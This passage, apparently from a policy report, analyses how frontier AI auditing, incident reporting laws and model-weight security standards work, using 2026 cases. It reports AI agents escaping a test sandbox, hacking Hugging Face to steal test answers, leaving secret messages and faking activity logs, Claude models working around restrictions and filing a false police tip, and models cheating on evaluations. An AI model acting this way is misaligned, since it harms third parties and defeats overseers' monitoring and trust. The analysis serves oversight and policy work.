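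This kind of testing can breach a product's terms of service, which often forbid users from getting around safeguards. The company may close the researcher's account. Researchers also worry about lawsuits under US laws against computer intrusion and against bypassing digital locks.

In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies for two promises in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue anyone who tested its model in good faith and followed its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would not suspend that person's account. Universities or another independent body could help decide who qualified, so that a company could not select only researchers friendly to it. More than 300 researchers, lawyers and others signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

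Some companies already protected people who looked for conventional security flaws, such as a way to read other users' conversations. This protection often did not cover research on a model's harmful behavior, and some companies reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

A criminal could pose as a researcher, so the proposal bases protection on what people do. Someone who used a model's answer to attack a hospital would have no defense, even if they called themselves a researcher. Telling the two apart is harder during testing, because a researcher and a criminal may type the same request. If a company had to be sure before suspending an account, it might react too late, which is one argument for registering researchers in advance.

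In 2025 Longpre, Klyman and colleagues extended the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, with rules for responsible testing, and asked developers to run disclosure programs that protect the people who report through them. They also wanted a shared center to pass reports to every affected company. A trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others, so a researcher who warns only one developer may leave other developers' customers exposed.

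No frontier AI law in California, New York, Illinois or the EU grants this safe harbor. The three state laws protect employees who report dangers but not outsiders who test products. The EU Code contains a partial, voluntary version. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against external evaluators who meet certain conditions, and generally not to delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These promises cover evaluators to whom the company has given access, so they do little for uninvited testers.

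American law offers a few narrower protections. Since 2022, Justice Department policy has directed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research as computer crime, but companies can still sue. In October 2024, the Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the ban on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that most obstacles to the research came from platforms' control of their own services, not from the ban. If so, an exemption would not have stopped a company from closing a researcher's account, and researchers were right to ask separately for protection against account closures.

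### Who could do the auditing

Few organizations have both the technical skill and the independence to audit frontier models. METR and similar nonprofits can test these models, but they are small and rely on companies for access. (METR's contact with OpenAI staff became part of a dispute over dismissals in October 2026.) Accounting and cybersecurity firms have many more auditors, who can trace records and interview managers, but most have not tested a model for dangerous abilities.

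Crowell & Moring cite projections that about 30 models will exceed the states' compute threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Illinois requires one audit per developer rather than per model, so the number of audits will rise more slowly than the number of models, but each auditor will have more to examine.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body to test advanced models. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can fine them or expel them from the business. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

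FINRA's members fund it, but the harm from this is limited because federal law requires most brokers to join, so they cannot switch to a more lenient regulator. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, also oversees FINRA's rules. If AI companies founded a similar body without a statute, a member that disliked a result could resign, and the largest companies might write standards that suited their own models. Hassabis's proposal therefore needs legislation that makes membership compulsory and puts the body under government oversight.

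Other executives have suggested different testers. Amodei wants evaluators with "employee-like access" inside each company to verify that it keeps its safety commitments. They would see internal deployments that an annual visitor could miss, but after years of working beside a company's staff, they may come to share its assumptions. Musk wants leading American and Chinese developers to test one another's models before release. Rivals have the skill and a strong incentive to find faults, but they might also benefit from exaggerating them, and they would get an early look at a competitor's product.

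The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill proposed in Congress, would require the largest developers to undergo an annual compliance audit by an independent private body, according to Lori Trahan's office (2026). Each developer would publish a redacted report and send it to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, the US Attorney General and any state attorneys general who opted in.

The bill also provides for independent verification organizations, as does Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of reactions released by Lori Trahan's office, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes this approach, argues for a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on frontier auditing, supported the bill but wanted Congress to clarify some auditing provisions.

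Competition could make verifiers faster and more inventive, but it could also reward lenient ones unless they lose their business for bad work. Real-world outcomes are a slow test of quality when the harm is a rare catastrophe. If a lax verifier's approvals created a 1% chance of disaster each year, there would still be about a 90% chance of no disaster in ten years (0.99^10). A regulator would therefore have to inspect verifiers' work directly instead of waiting for a disaster to expose the bad ones.

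### When the audited company pays

In Illinois and under the accord, the company chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who writes a harsh report may lose the next contract. This pressure could be severe because there are so few large frontier developers. An auditing firm with five clients paying equal fees would lose a fifth of its income if one left.

A ban on shareholdings does not remove this incentive. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved the energy company Enron's misleading accounts, earned about $25 million for auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for consulting. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors of listed companies from selling many other services to the same clients, required the partners in charge of audits to rotate, and created a public board to inspect audit firms. All three remedies could apply to AI auditors, but the Illinois independence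 rule, as the law firms describe it, covers only financial interests.

Better evidence comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this system for a random group of plants. The regulator assigned these plants' auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and accurate auditors earned more in the second year.

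Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then cut their emissions. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show the separate effects of assigning auditors at random and repeating inspections. Pollution is also easier to check with a second measurement than the quality of a safety decision is. But the auditors had the same training under both systems, so the misreporting came largely from their incentives.

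A legislature could adapt this design for frontier AI by collecting a fee from every large developer and having a public agency assign and pay the auditors. According to Levi and colleagues, Illinois's emergency management agency can already charge large frontier developers a share of the cost of administering the Act. Random assignment would work poorly if only two or three firms were qualified, so a state might begin with central payment and repeat checks, then add random assignment as the number of auditors grew.

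*Frontier AI Auditing* likewise calls for credible oversight of auditors, clear liability rules and rapid growth in the number of auditors. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wanted common measurement standards, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks and a duty to fix the problems evaluators find. The Illinois auditor must recommend improvements, but the law firms' accounts describe no separate duty for the developer to adopt them.

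## Incident reporting

An annual audit may uncover a dangerous event months after it happened, when other companies have already made the same mistake. Researchers have therefore also asked developers to report such events promptly, including near misses, and to share what they learn. This request had nearly unanimous support in the 2023 survey. California and the EU now require incident reporting, and New York and Illinois will require it from January 1, 2027. The state laws exclude most events in which nobody is physically harmed.

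### The aviation model

A near miss is an event that could easily have caused serious harm but did not. For example, a pilot might misread a sign, start to cross a runway in use and stop just in time. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and publishes its findings. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can voluntarily report near misses to a separate program, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names, looks for patterns, and publishes warnings and a searchable database of the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates pilots, generally does not penalize an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and it involved no crime or accident.

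Recording near misses is valuable because they are much more common than disasters. If one in 1,000 failures of some kind caused serious harm, people who recorded only the harmful failures would learn of the weakness after 1,000 failures on average.

AI companies saw the benefit of sharing information about incidents in July 2026. After OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its test logs. An Anthropic manager told California legislators in August that the company had found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organizations, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Anthropic knew what to look for from OpenAI's announcement. A confidential report to a state office would have given Anthropic that information only if the office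 had passed on the warning.

The 2025 California report, written by an expert group, recommended incident reporting as a near-term priority, and SB 53 was an attempt to put that advice into law, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The purpose is to make sure the state tracks severe or high-risk events and deals with them in time, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

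### Which events count

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. It is any of the following:

- **Weights.** Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe.** A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- **Loss of control.** A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
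- **Deception.** A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The behavior must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it does not count if it occurs in an evaluation designed to bring it out.

Only the deception category covers events that harm nobody. Under SB 53, a developer whose model weights were stolen would not have to report the theft until someone was injured as a result. The statutes do not define "loss of control" or "deceptive techniques".

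Two earlier bills, the vetoed S.B. 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act, went further. Their reportable incidents included the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of a developer's controls, and a model acting without a user's request. An incident had to show an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be injured.

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

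- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition also requires harm, but the threshold is much lower, and one death or one badly damaged building could meet it. The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights, so a signatory would have to report the theft in the example above.

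The Code also partly meets the researchers' request on near misses. When a signatory reports a serious incident, it must include related patterns from its monitoring, which can include data on near misses. It does not have to report a near miss unconnected to a serious incident, so the EU, like the three states, does not require near misses to be reported in their own right.

### From discovery to publication

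In California, a frontier developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. The Assembly analysis describes the period as 15 days from the incident itself, which would be stricter. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The duty covers every frontier developer, not only the large ones.

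New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report an incident. In New York, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has, according to the text in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test.

When the reporting period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. Suppose that on March 3 a company has good reason to suspect an incident, but it does not finish investigating until March 20. In New York and Illinois, the report would be due on March 6. California's law does not specify how certain a company must be before it has "discovered" an incident, so the company could argue that it had until April 4.

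The states ask for little information. California's reporting form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer may amend its report later, but the law does not require it to explain the cause. Members of the public can also report incidents through the same confidential portal, which is described in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, from the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

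The EU Code gives a signatory two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. These periods start on the day the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must eventually cover the chain of events, the harm, the company's response and the root cause, including any safeguards that failed.

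| | Trigger | First report due | Recipient | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (enacted) | The four categories above | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for urgent risks | Anonymized annual summary from January 1, 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act (enacted, starts January 1, 2027) | Same as California | 72 hours after determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours for urgent risks | Office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority for urgent risks | Annual report by the office |
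| Illinois SB 315 (enacted, starts January 1, 2027) | Same as California | 72 hours after reasonable belief; 24 hours for urgent risks | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and Attorney General; a suitable authority for urgent risks | Anonymized annual summary, first due by January 1, 2029 |
| EU AI Act (enacted) | Serious harm of the kinds listed in the Act | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine publication |
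| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Same as the Act | No routine publication |

California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and Illinois exempts them from its Freedom of Information Act. Officials in both states may send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after weighing risks to trade secrets and security, but they don't have to send them to anyone. Neither state's incident reporting law provides for warning other developers.

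The annual summaries must be anonymous and combine information from different incidents. With so few frontier developers, these requirements may leave little to publish. If a state received two reports in a year, almost any useful detail could identify the company. Unlike California's summary, Illinois's must also include other information relevant to frontier safety and any changes to the Act that the agency recommends.

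South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of very large systems to set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and to submit the results of their risk-management work to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act sets no deadline for reporting an individual incident.

China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 1, 2025, set shorter reporting deadlines than any of the AI laws. Network operators must report a sufficiently serious incident within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one hour. The rules cover AI companies as network operators. They concern damage to networks and data, so a developer would probably not have to report a model that deceived it without damaging either.

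### The Hugging Face break-in under each law

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking and confined the models to an isolated environment. Groups of AI agents, built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, got out of that environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to try to steal the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to leave the environment or attack another company.

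The attack took place between July 9 and 13, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, and announced on July 16 that an AI agent had broken in. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that the agents were its own. It later said it had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face customers' data.

July 21 is therefore the latest date on which OpenAI could have discovered the incident, and the table shows each deadline counted from that date. If OpenAI identified its models earlier, the deadlines would have been earlier.

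| | In force in July 2026? | Did the event meet the definition? | Latest deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | State officials concluded that it did not; the deception category is arguable | August 5, if covered |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Same definition as California | July 24, if the law had applied |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Same definition as California | July 24, if the law had applied |
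| EU AI Act, with the Code | Yes, but the Commission could not impose fines until August 2 | Probably, under the Code's cybersecurity category; doubtful under the Act alone | July 26 |

Three of California's four categories do not apply, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the fourth, deception, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, soon after OpenAI's announcement, and found each part of it uncertain.

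The agents had to use deceptive techniques against OpenAI. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence for deception is now stronger because a later METR investigation found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local (2026). About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

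Lawyers could also disagree about the exception for evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads it as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the statute excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI apparently did not anticipate an attack on a real company, so their narrower reading fits the wording better.

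The hardest requirement to meet is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The agents carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and escaped their developer's control, and the definition of catastrophic risk includes both. But it also requires a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or very large property damage, and stealing test answers falls far short of that.

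Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold". He did not explain which part of the definition it failed to meet. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, described the law as requiring 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. That is true of the catastrophe category, but the loss-of-control category requires only one injury, and the deception category requires none. If a senior legislator and the agency both discuss the law mainly in terms of mass harm, companies are unlikely to interpret the deception category broadly.

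Neither the New York law nor the Illinois law had taken effect. A company covered by either law would have less time to report a similar incident in January 2027, but the incident would raise the same questions about the definition. The new laws will therefore not make many more events reportable.

OpenAI has signed the EU's Code, which can require a report within five days when a cyberattack involves one of its models. OpenAI could argue that the AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, but that argument is stronger for the unreleased model than for GPT-5.6, which was already in preview and went on general release on July 9. It is less clear whether the Act alone would require a report, because the break-in may not have caused "serious harm" to property. The AI Office does not have to publish incident reports, so the public may never learn whether OpenAI filed one.

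Even if California's law had applied, the report could have been very short. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know, including how hard the environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen warning signs. Snow testified that OpenAI had detected similar behavior in the weeks before the attack but had not fixed the problem in time.

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigate on limited terms. They examined 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had handled the incident. The EU Code's requirement to explain the root cause would cover some of what they left out.

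### Smaller events

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It reported that Anthropic's Claude models had acted on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, when they should not have. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

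In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic took about two months to find and report the event, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

The false tip would not be a critical safety incident in any of the three states. It injured nobody, and the model misled the police, not its developer. The duty also covers only models above the compute threshold, and Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller models. California and Illinois encourage but do not require developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold. The tip would probably not count in the EU either, because it caused no serious harm and the model used a form open to everyone.

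The two-month delay would not have broken any of these laws either. Every deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident or has reason to suspect it, so a company that monitors its models poorly gets more time to report. The EU Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to look for incidents, for example in news reports, research papers and incident databases.

The laws also do not cover more serious events. Snow told legislators that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all voluntarily disclosed cases in which their models entered the live systems of real businesses. Mission Local cites a Reuters report of another case, in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May. SB 53 did not cover that case either. Other companies may have had similar incidents without disclosing them.

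A single false tip from a model hardly needs an urgent investigation, but it is useful as evidence of a pattern, because a model that ignores a restriction in order to fill in a harmless form might also ignore one in order to make a false emergency call. A developer could list such events in a short quarterly report so officials could see whether they were becoming more common.

OpenAI's August proposal to strengthen SB 53 defines a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The Hugging Face attack would meet this definition, and a failed attempt might too, because the definition includes conduct that "could" bypass controls. The false tip would not, because submitting a public form bypasses no security controls. The proposal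 would therefore cover the type of event that had just embarrassed OpenAI, but not unintended actions in general.

### What California has received

The number of incidents developers have reported under SB 53 is not public. When Bauer-Kahan asked at the August hearing whether the portal had received any reports, Snow replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and gave no number. Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. The first annual summary is not due until January 2027.

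The definition is so narrow that a developer could comply fully and never file a report, so the lack of a figure does not show that companies are hiding reportable incidents. But the legislature would also learn little from an empty record about how safe the models are. After the summer's break-ins, state officials briefed developers on their reporting duties and began writing procedures for responding to serious reports.

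Most of what Californians know about these events comes from the companies and the outsiders they gave access to. Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced an investigation of the OpenAI attack, which could produce more information than an incident report. But such investigations usually begin after an event has become public, so they cannot replace a duty to report incidents to the state.

### Too many reports

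A broader definition could produce more reports than officials can read. If a state received 1,000 reports a year and each took two working days to check, it would need about nine full-time investigators. Officials could also miss a serious warning among the trivial ones. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to have AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents.

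Anthropic's search of its logs suggests that a well-chosen trigger would not have this effect. The 141,000 logs contained three cases of models entering real organizations' systems, so a duty to report every such entry would have produced three reports. A duty to report every time a model cheated on a test might have produced thousands, since METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tasks.

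Arnold and Llerena suggest adjusting reporting requirements to the danger an incident poses. In an emergency, a company would first send a simple notice and provide the details later. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports. California will need a system of this kind in any case. Singer, Bateman and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

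### Reports as evidence against the company

A company that reports its own failure may be giving evidence to a prosecutor or a plaintiff. Participants in the 2023 expert workshop raised the same concern about risk disclosures. The state laws reduce this risk only slightly. An exemption from public records laws keeps a report from journalists, but it does not stop an attorney general from using the report. In Illinois, every report goes directly to the Attorney General, who also enforces the Act. A cautious lawyer might advise a company to read the definition of an incident narrowly, or to avoid looking too closely for incidents.

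Voluntary disclosure has the same drawback, and Arnold and Llerena argue that voluntary systems also expose cooperative companies to more scrutiny than uncooperative ones. OpenAI, for example, published an account of the Hugging Face attack and now faces an investigation, while a competitor that said nothing about a similar event would face none. A legal duty to report would apply to both kinds of company, provided that the state could penalize those that failed to comply.

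Legislators could also give limited protection to companies that promptly report near misses, as aviation regulators do for pilots. The protection should not cover events that injured people, because a negligent developer could then escape responsibility by reporting them. Similarly, a pilot who causes an accident cannot avoid a penalty by reporting it. A separate body could receive the near-miss reports, as NASA does for aviation, and publish the lessons without naming the company or explaining how to repeat an attack. None of the three state laws creates such a body or offers such protection.

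### Unclear definitions

Companies can reasonably complain that they do not know what they have to report. At the August hearing, OpenAI's representative said that "loss of control" had both technical and legal meanings, and that he could not yet classify the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI had announced almost three weeks earlier. A 72-hour reporting deadline does little if a company needs a month to decide whether an incident meets the definition.

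Arnold and Llerena object that the deception category requires a company to establish facts that an incident report is supposed to help officials discover. They would keep deception and loss of control as sufficient but not necessary reasons to report. They propose instead asking which events, such as unexpected behavior, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures, would most change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks.

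This is a good guide for legislators but would be a poor legal test, because developers would disagree about what was unexpected. A test based on observable events would be easier to apply, because a developer could usually recognize them without deciding what the model had intended. A law could require a report whenever a model enters another organization's systems without permission, reaches a network the developer had tried to keep it off, or disables monitoring of its activity, and whenever anyone copies model weights without authorization.

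Any fixed list would eventually go out of date, so Arnold and Llerena also want to give regulators limited power to revise the rules. New York's office will have some rulemaking power. California's annual review of definitions covers "frontier model" and the two classes of developer, but not "critical safety incident", so the legislature would have to reconsider that definition on its own initiative.

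## Security of model weights

Developers cannot recover stolen model weights by reporting the theft, so AI researchers and lab staff have asked them to make theft much harder. Their most demanding requests are for protection against foreign intelligence services. The EU requires an adequate level of security for models with systemic risk. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to describe their security practices but set no minimum standard.

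### What a thief gains

A developer controls a closed model partly through the servers that run it. Filters on those servers block dangerous requests, staff look for suspicious patterns of use, and the company can close a customer's account. A stolen copy has none of these protections. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could remove such safeguards and distribute the altered model widely.

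Stealing a model also saves the cost of building one. RAND, a US research organization with long experience in national security, cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). By comparison, running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less for about 750 words.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. However, RAND points to leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Both models spread online after the companies had shared them with selected outsiders.

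Securing the weights doesn't protect everything valuable about a model. In September 2026, three US agencies warned that Chinese companies were training new models on the answers of existing ones, a method called distillation (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Research ideas are even harder to contain. RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, notes that a brief conversation can give some of them away.

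### RAND's five security levels

For the 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies. It listed 38 methods that could help someone steal weights, including password guessing, bribery of staff and armed break-ins. It also defined five security levels, each based on the attackers it should withstand. The examples of attacks in this table are hypothetical.

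| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example | Some of the added protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A hobbyist tries leaked passwords on thousands of companies | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | A criminal sends employees a link to a fake login page | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
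| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | An angry engineer tries to copy the weights before resigning | Approval by several people for sensitive access, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | An intelligence agency uses a software flaw unknown to the software's maker | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
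| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A state combines several secret flaws, a recruited employee and tampered equipment | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production, eight independent layers |

The limit on outgoing data works because frontier models are so large. A thief could copy a two-terabyte model in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. If the hardware lets out only one megabyte a second, the theft takes 23 days, which gives the security team much longer to notice. Some of RAND's experts considered this measure extremely useful and inexpensive in practice, while others thought it would be ineffective and would seriously hamper legitimate work.

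A company can't make up for a weakness in one area by spending more in another. Excellent software security does little against a bribed administrator, and an attacker who finds a forgotten backup copy can avoid all the protections around the original.

### Requests and warnings from staff

Most specialists in the 2023 survey wanted labs to guard against espionage and eventually match the security of intelligence agencies. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wanted governments to be ready to require defenses against state-backed hackers.

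Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written an internal memo about the company's security in 2023. The memo argued that security was far too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key technical secrets. He said he sent it to members of the board after a major security incident some weeks later, and that the human resources department then gave him a formal warning.

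OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, alleging that he had leaked information. He replied that the allegedly leaked document was a harmless set of notes on safety, and that the company had told him his memo was a major reason it fired him rather than warning him. OpenAI told The New York Times that his security concerns "did not lead to his separation". It also disputed his description of its security and said it had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined. Aschenbrenner said the incident happened after his memo, so either the accounts conflict or they concern different incidents.

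William Saunders, another former OpenAI employee, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that there were long periods when he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models. SL3 addresses this kind of insider threat.

In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026), OpenAI asks governments to require developers, and the firms that run or deploy their models, to secure the systems they control. The document cites the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that the whole industry needs stronger standards.

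### Describing a practice and meeting a standard

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer's safety framework to describe its approach to cybersecurity practices that "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". New York's framework rules cover the same subject, and Illinois's law follows the same general model. None of the three laws specifies which attackers the protections must stop.

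A company could accurately state in its framework that it encrypts its weights and gives access only to staff who need it, even if 2,000 employees have access and any of them could copy the weights to a personal drive. The company would have described its practices and followed them, but it would fail a standard such as SL3 because an insider could easily steal the model.

A developer that promises stronger security must keep its promise, but it is allowed to redact the details, so the public may not see enough to judge the protections. A start-up below the revenue threshold could train an equally dangerous model without having to describe how it protects the weights.

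California's vetoed S.B. 1047 would have gone further by requiring "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" appropriate to the model's risks and the threat from sophisticated attackers. A court could have found a company's security unreasonable even if the company had described it honestly.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. This legal standard is vague, but the Code of Practice makes it more concrete by having each signatory set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its protections should stop. These must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". As *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains, the Code also covers self-exfiltration, in which a model copies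 itself out of the developer's control, and calls for companies to test their defenses with simulated attacks.

The Code's minimum is close to SL3, a level that a March 2025 draft named but the final version does not. Signatories can argue about how skilled an insider they must be able to stop, and they decide whether a foreign state is an "expected" attacker. The AI Office can at least compare a company's security with a stated goal. Officials in the three US states can do this only if the company has chosen to set one.

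The state laws generally require developers to report a theft of weights only once someone has been hurt. In its June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommends counting any unauthorized removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. That would let officials start looking for the stolen model before anyone used it to cause harm.

### Standards published in 2025 and 2026

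RAND presented its levels as advice, not as rules for certifying companies. Other organizations have begun to turn them into something closer to a checklist. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), issued in March and updated in June, adapts the US government's catalog of security controls to AI data centers. It has 43 controls and aims to protect against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. This version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staffing because companies must plan them years in advance.

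Another industry standard, the security company OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, ties model weights to approved hardware so that a stolen file should be useless on other machines. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips, so it did not show that the system would withstand an attack.

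The UK government published a voluntary code on the cybersecurity of AI in January 2025. It covers AI systems in general and sets no level of protection against state attackers. A US proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have federal agencies and the national laboratories define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards required at each, as the Energy Department does for nuclear facilities. No law in California, New York, Illinois or the EU requires a developer to meet any of RAND's five security levels.

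### What companies say they can withstand

Anthropic has described the limits of its security in unusual detail. The protections for its more dangerous models, which its policy calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), are meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders and state attackers using chains of previously unknown software flaws are out of scope, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's report. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can reliably stop such attackers.

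The summary lists ten of Anthropic's controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to weights, and hardware security keys. Anthropic redacted caveats about six of them without saying which six. Publishing a weakness can help an attacker, but the redactions prevent outsiders from judging how well the controls work. An auditor with access to the full text could check the controls without revealing the details.

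Companies can also change what their own standards cover. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic amended its policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers. The earlier version had expressly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Eight days after the amendment, the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic disclosed the change. SB 53, not yet in force, would have allowed it if the company also published a justification.

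Other promises depend on what a model can do. Stelling and colleagues quote one company's framework, under which the company would adopt measures based on RAND's report "if and when" its models proved proficient in specified dangerous areas. The measures would make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers and "eventually" for states. Waiting saves money while models are weak, but some of the necessary work takes years and must begin before models reach that level.

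On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully" at that level. Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). An outside assessment could miss protections as well as weaknesses. But Anthropic itself acknowledged in its August report that its security would not reliably stop a capable state.

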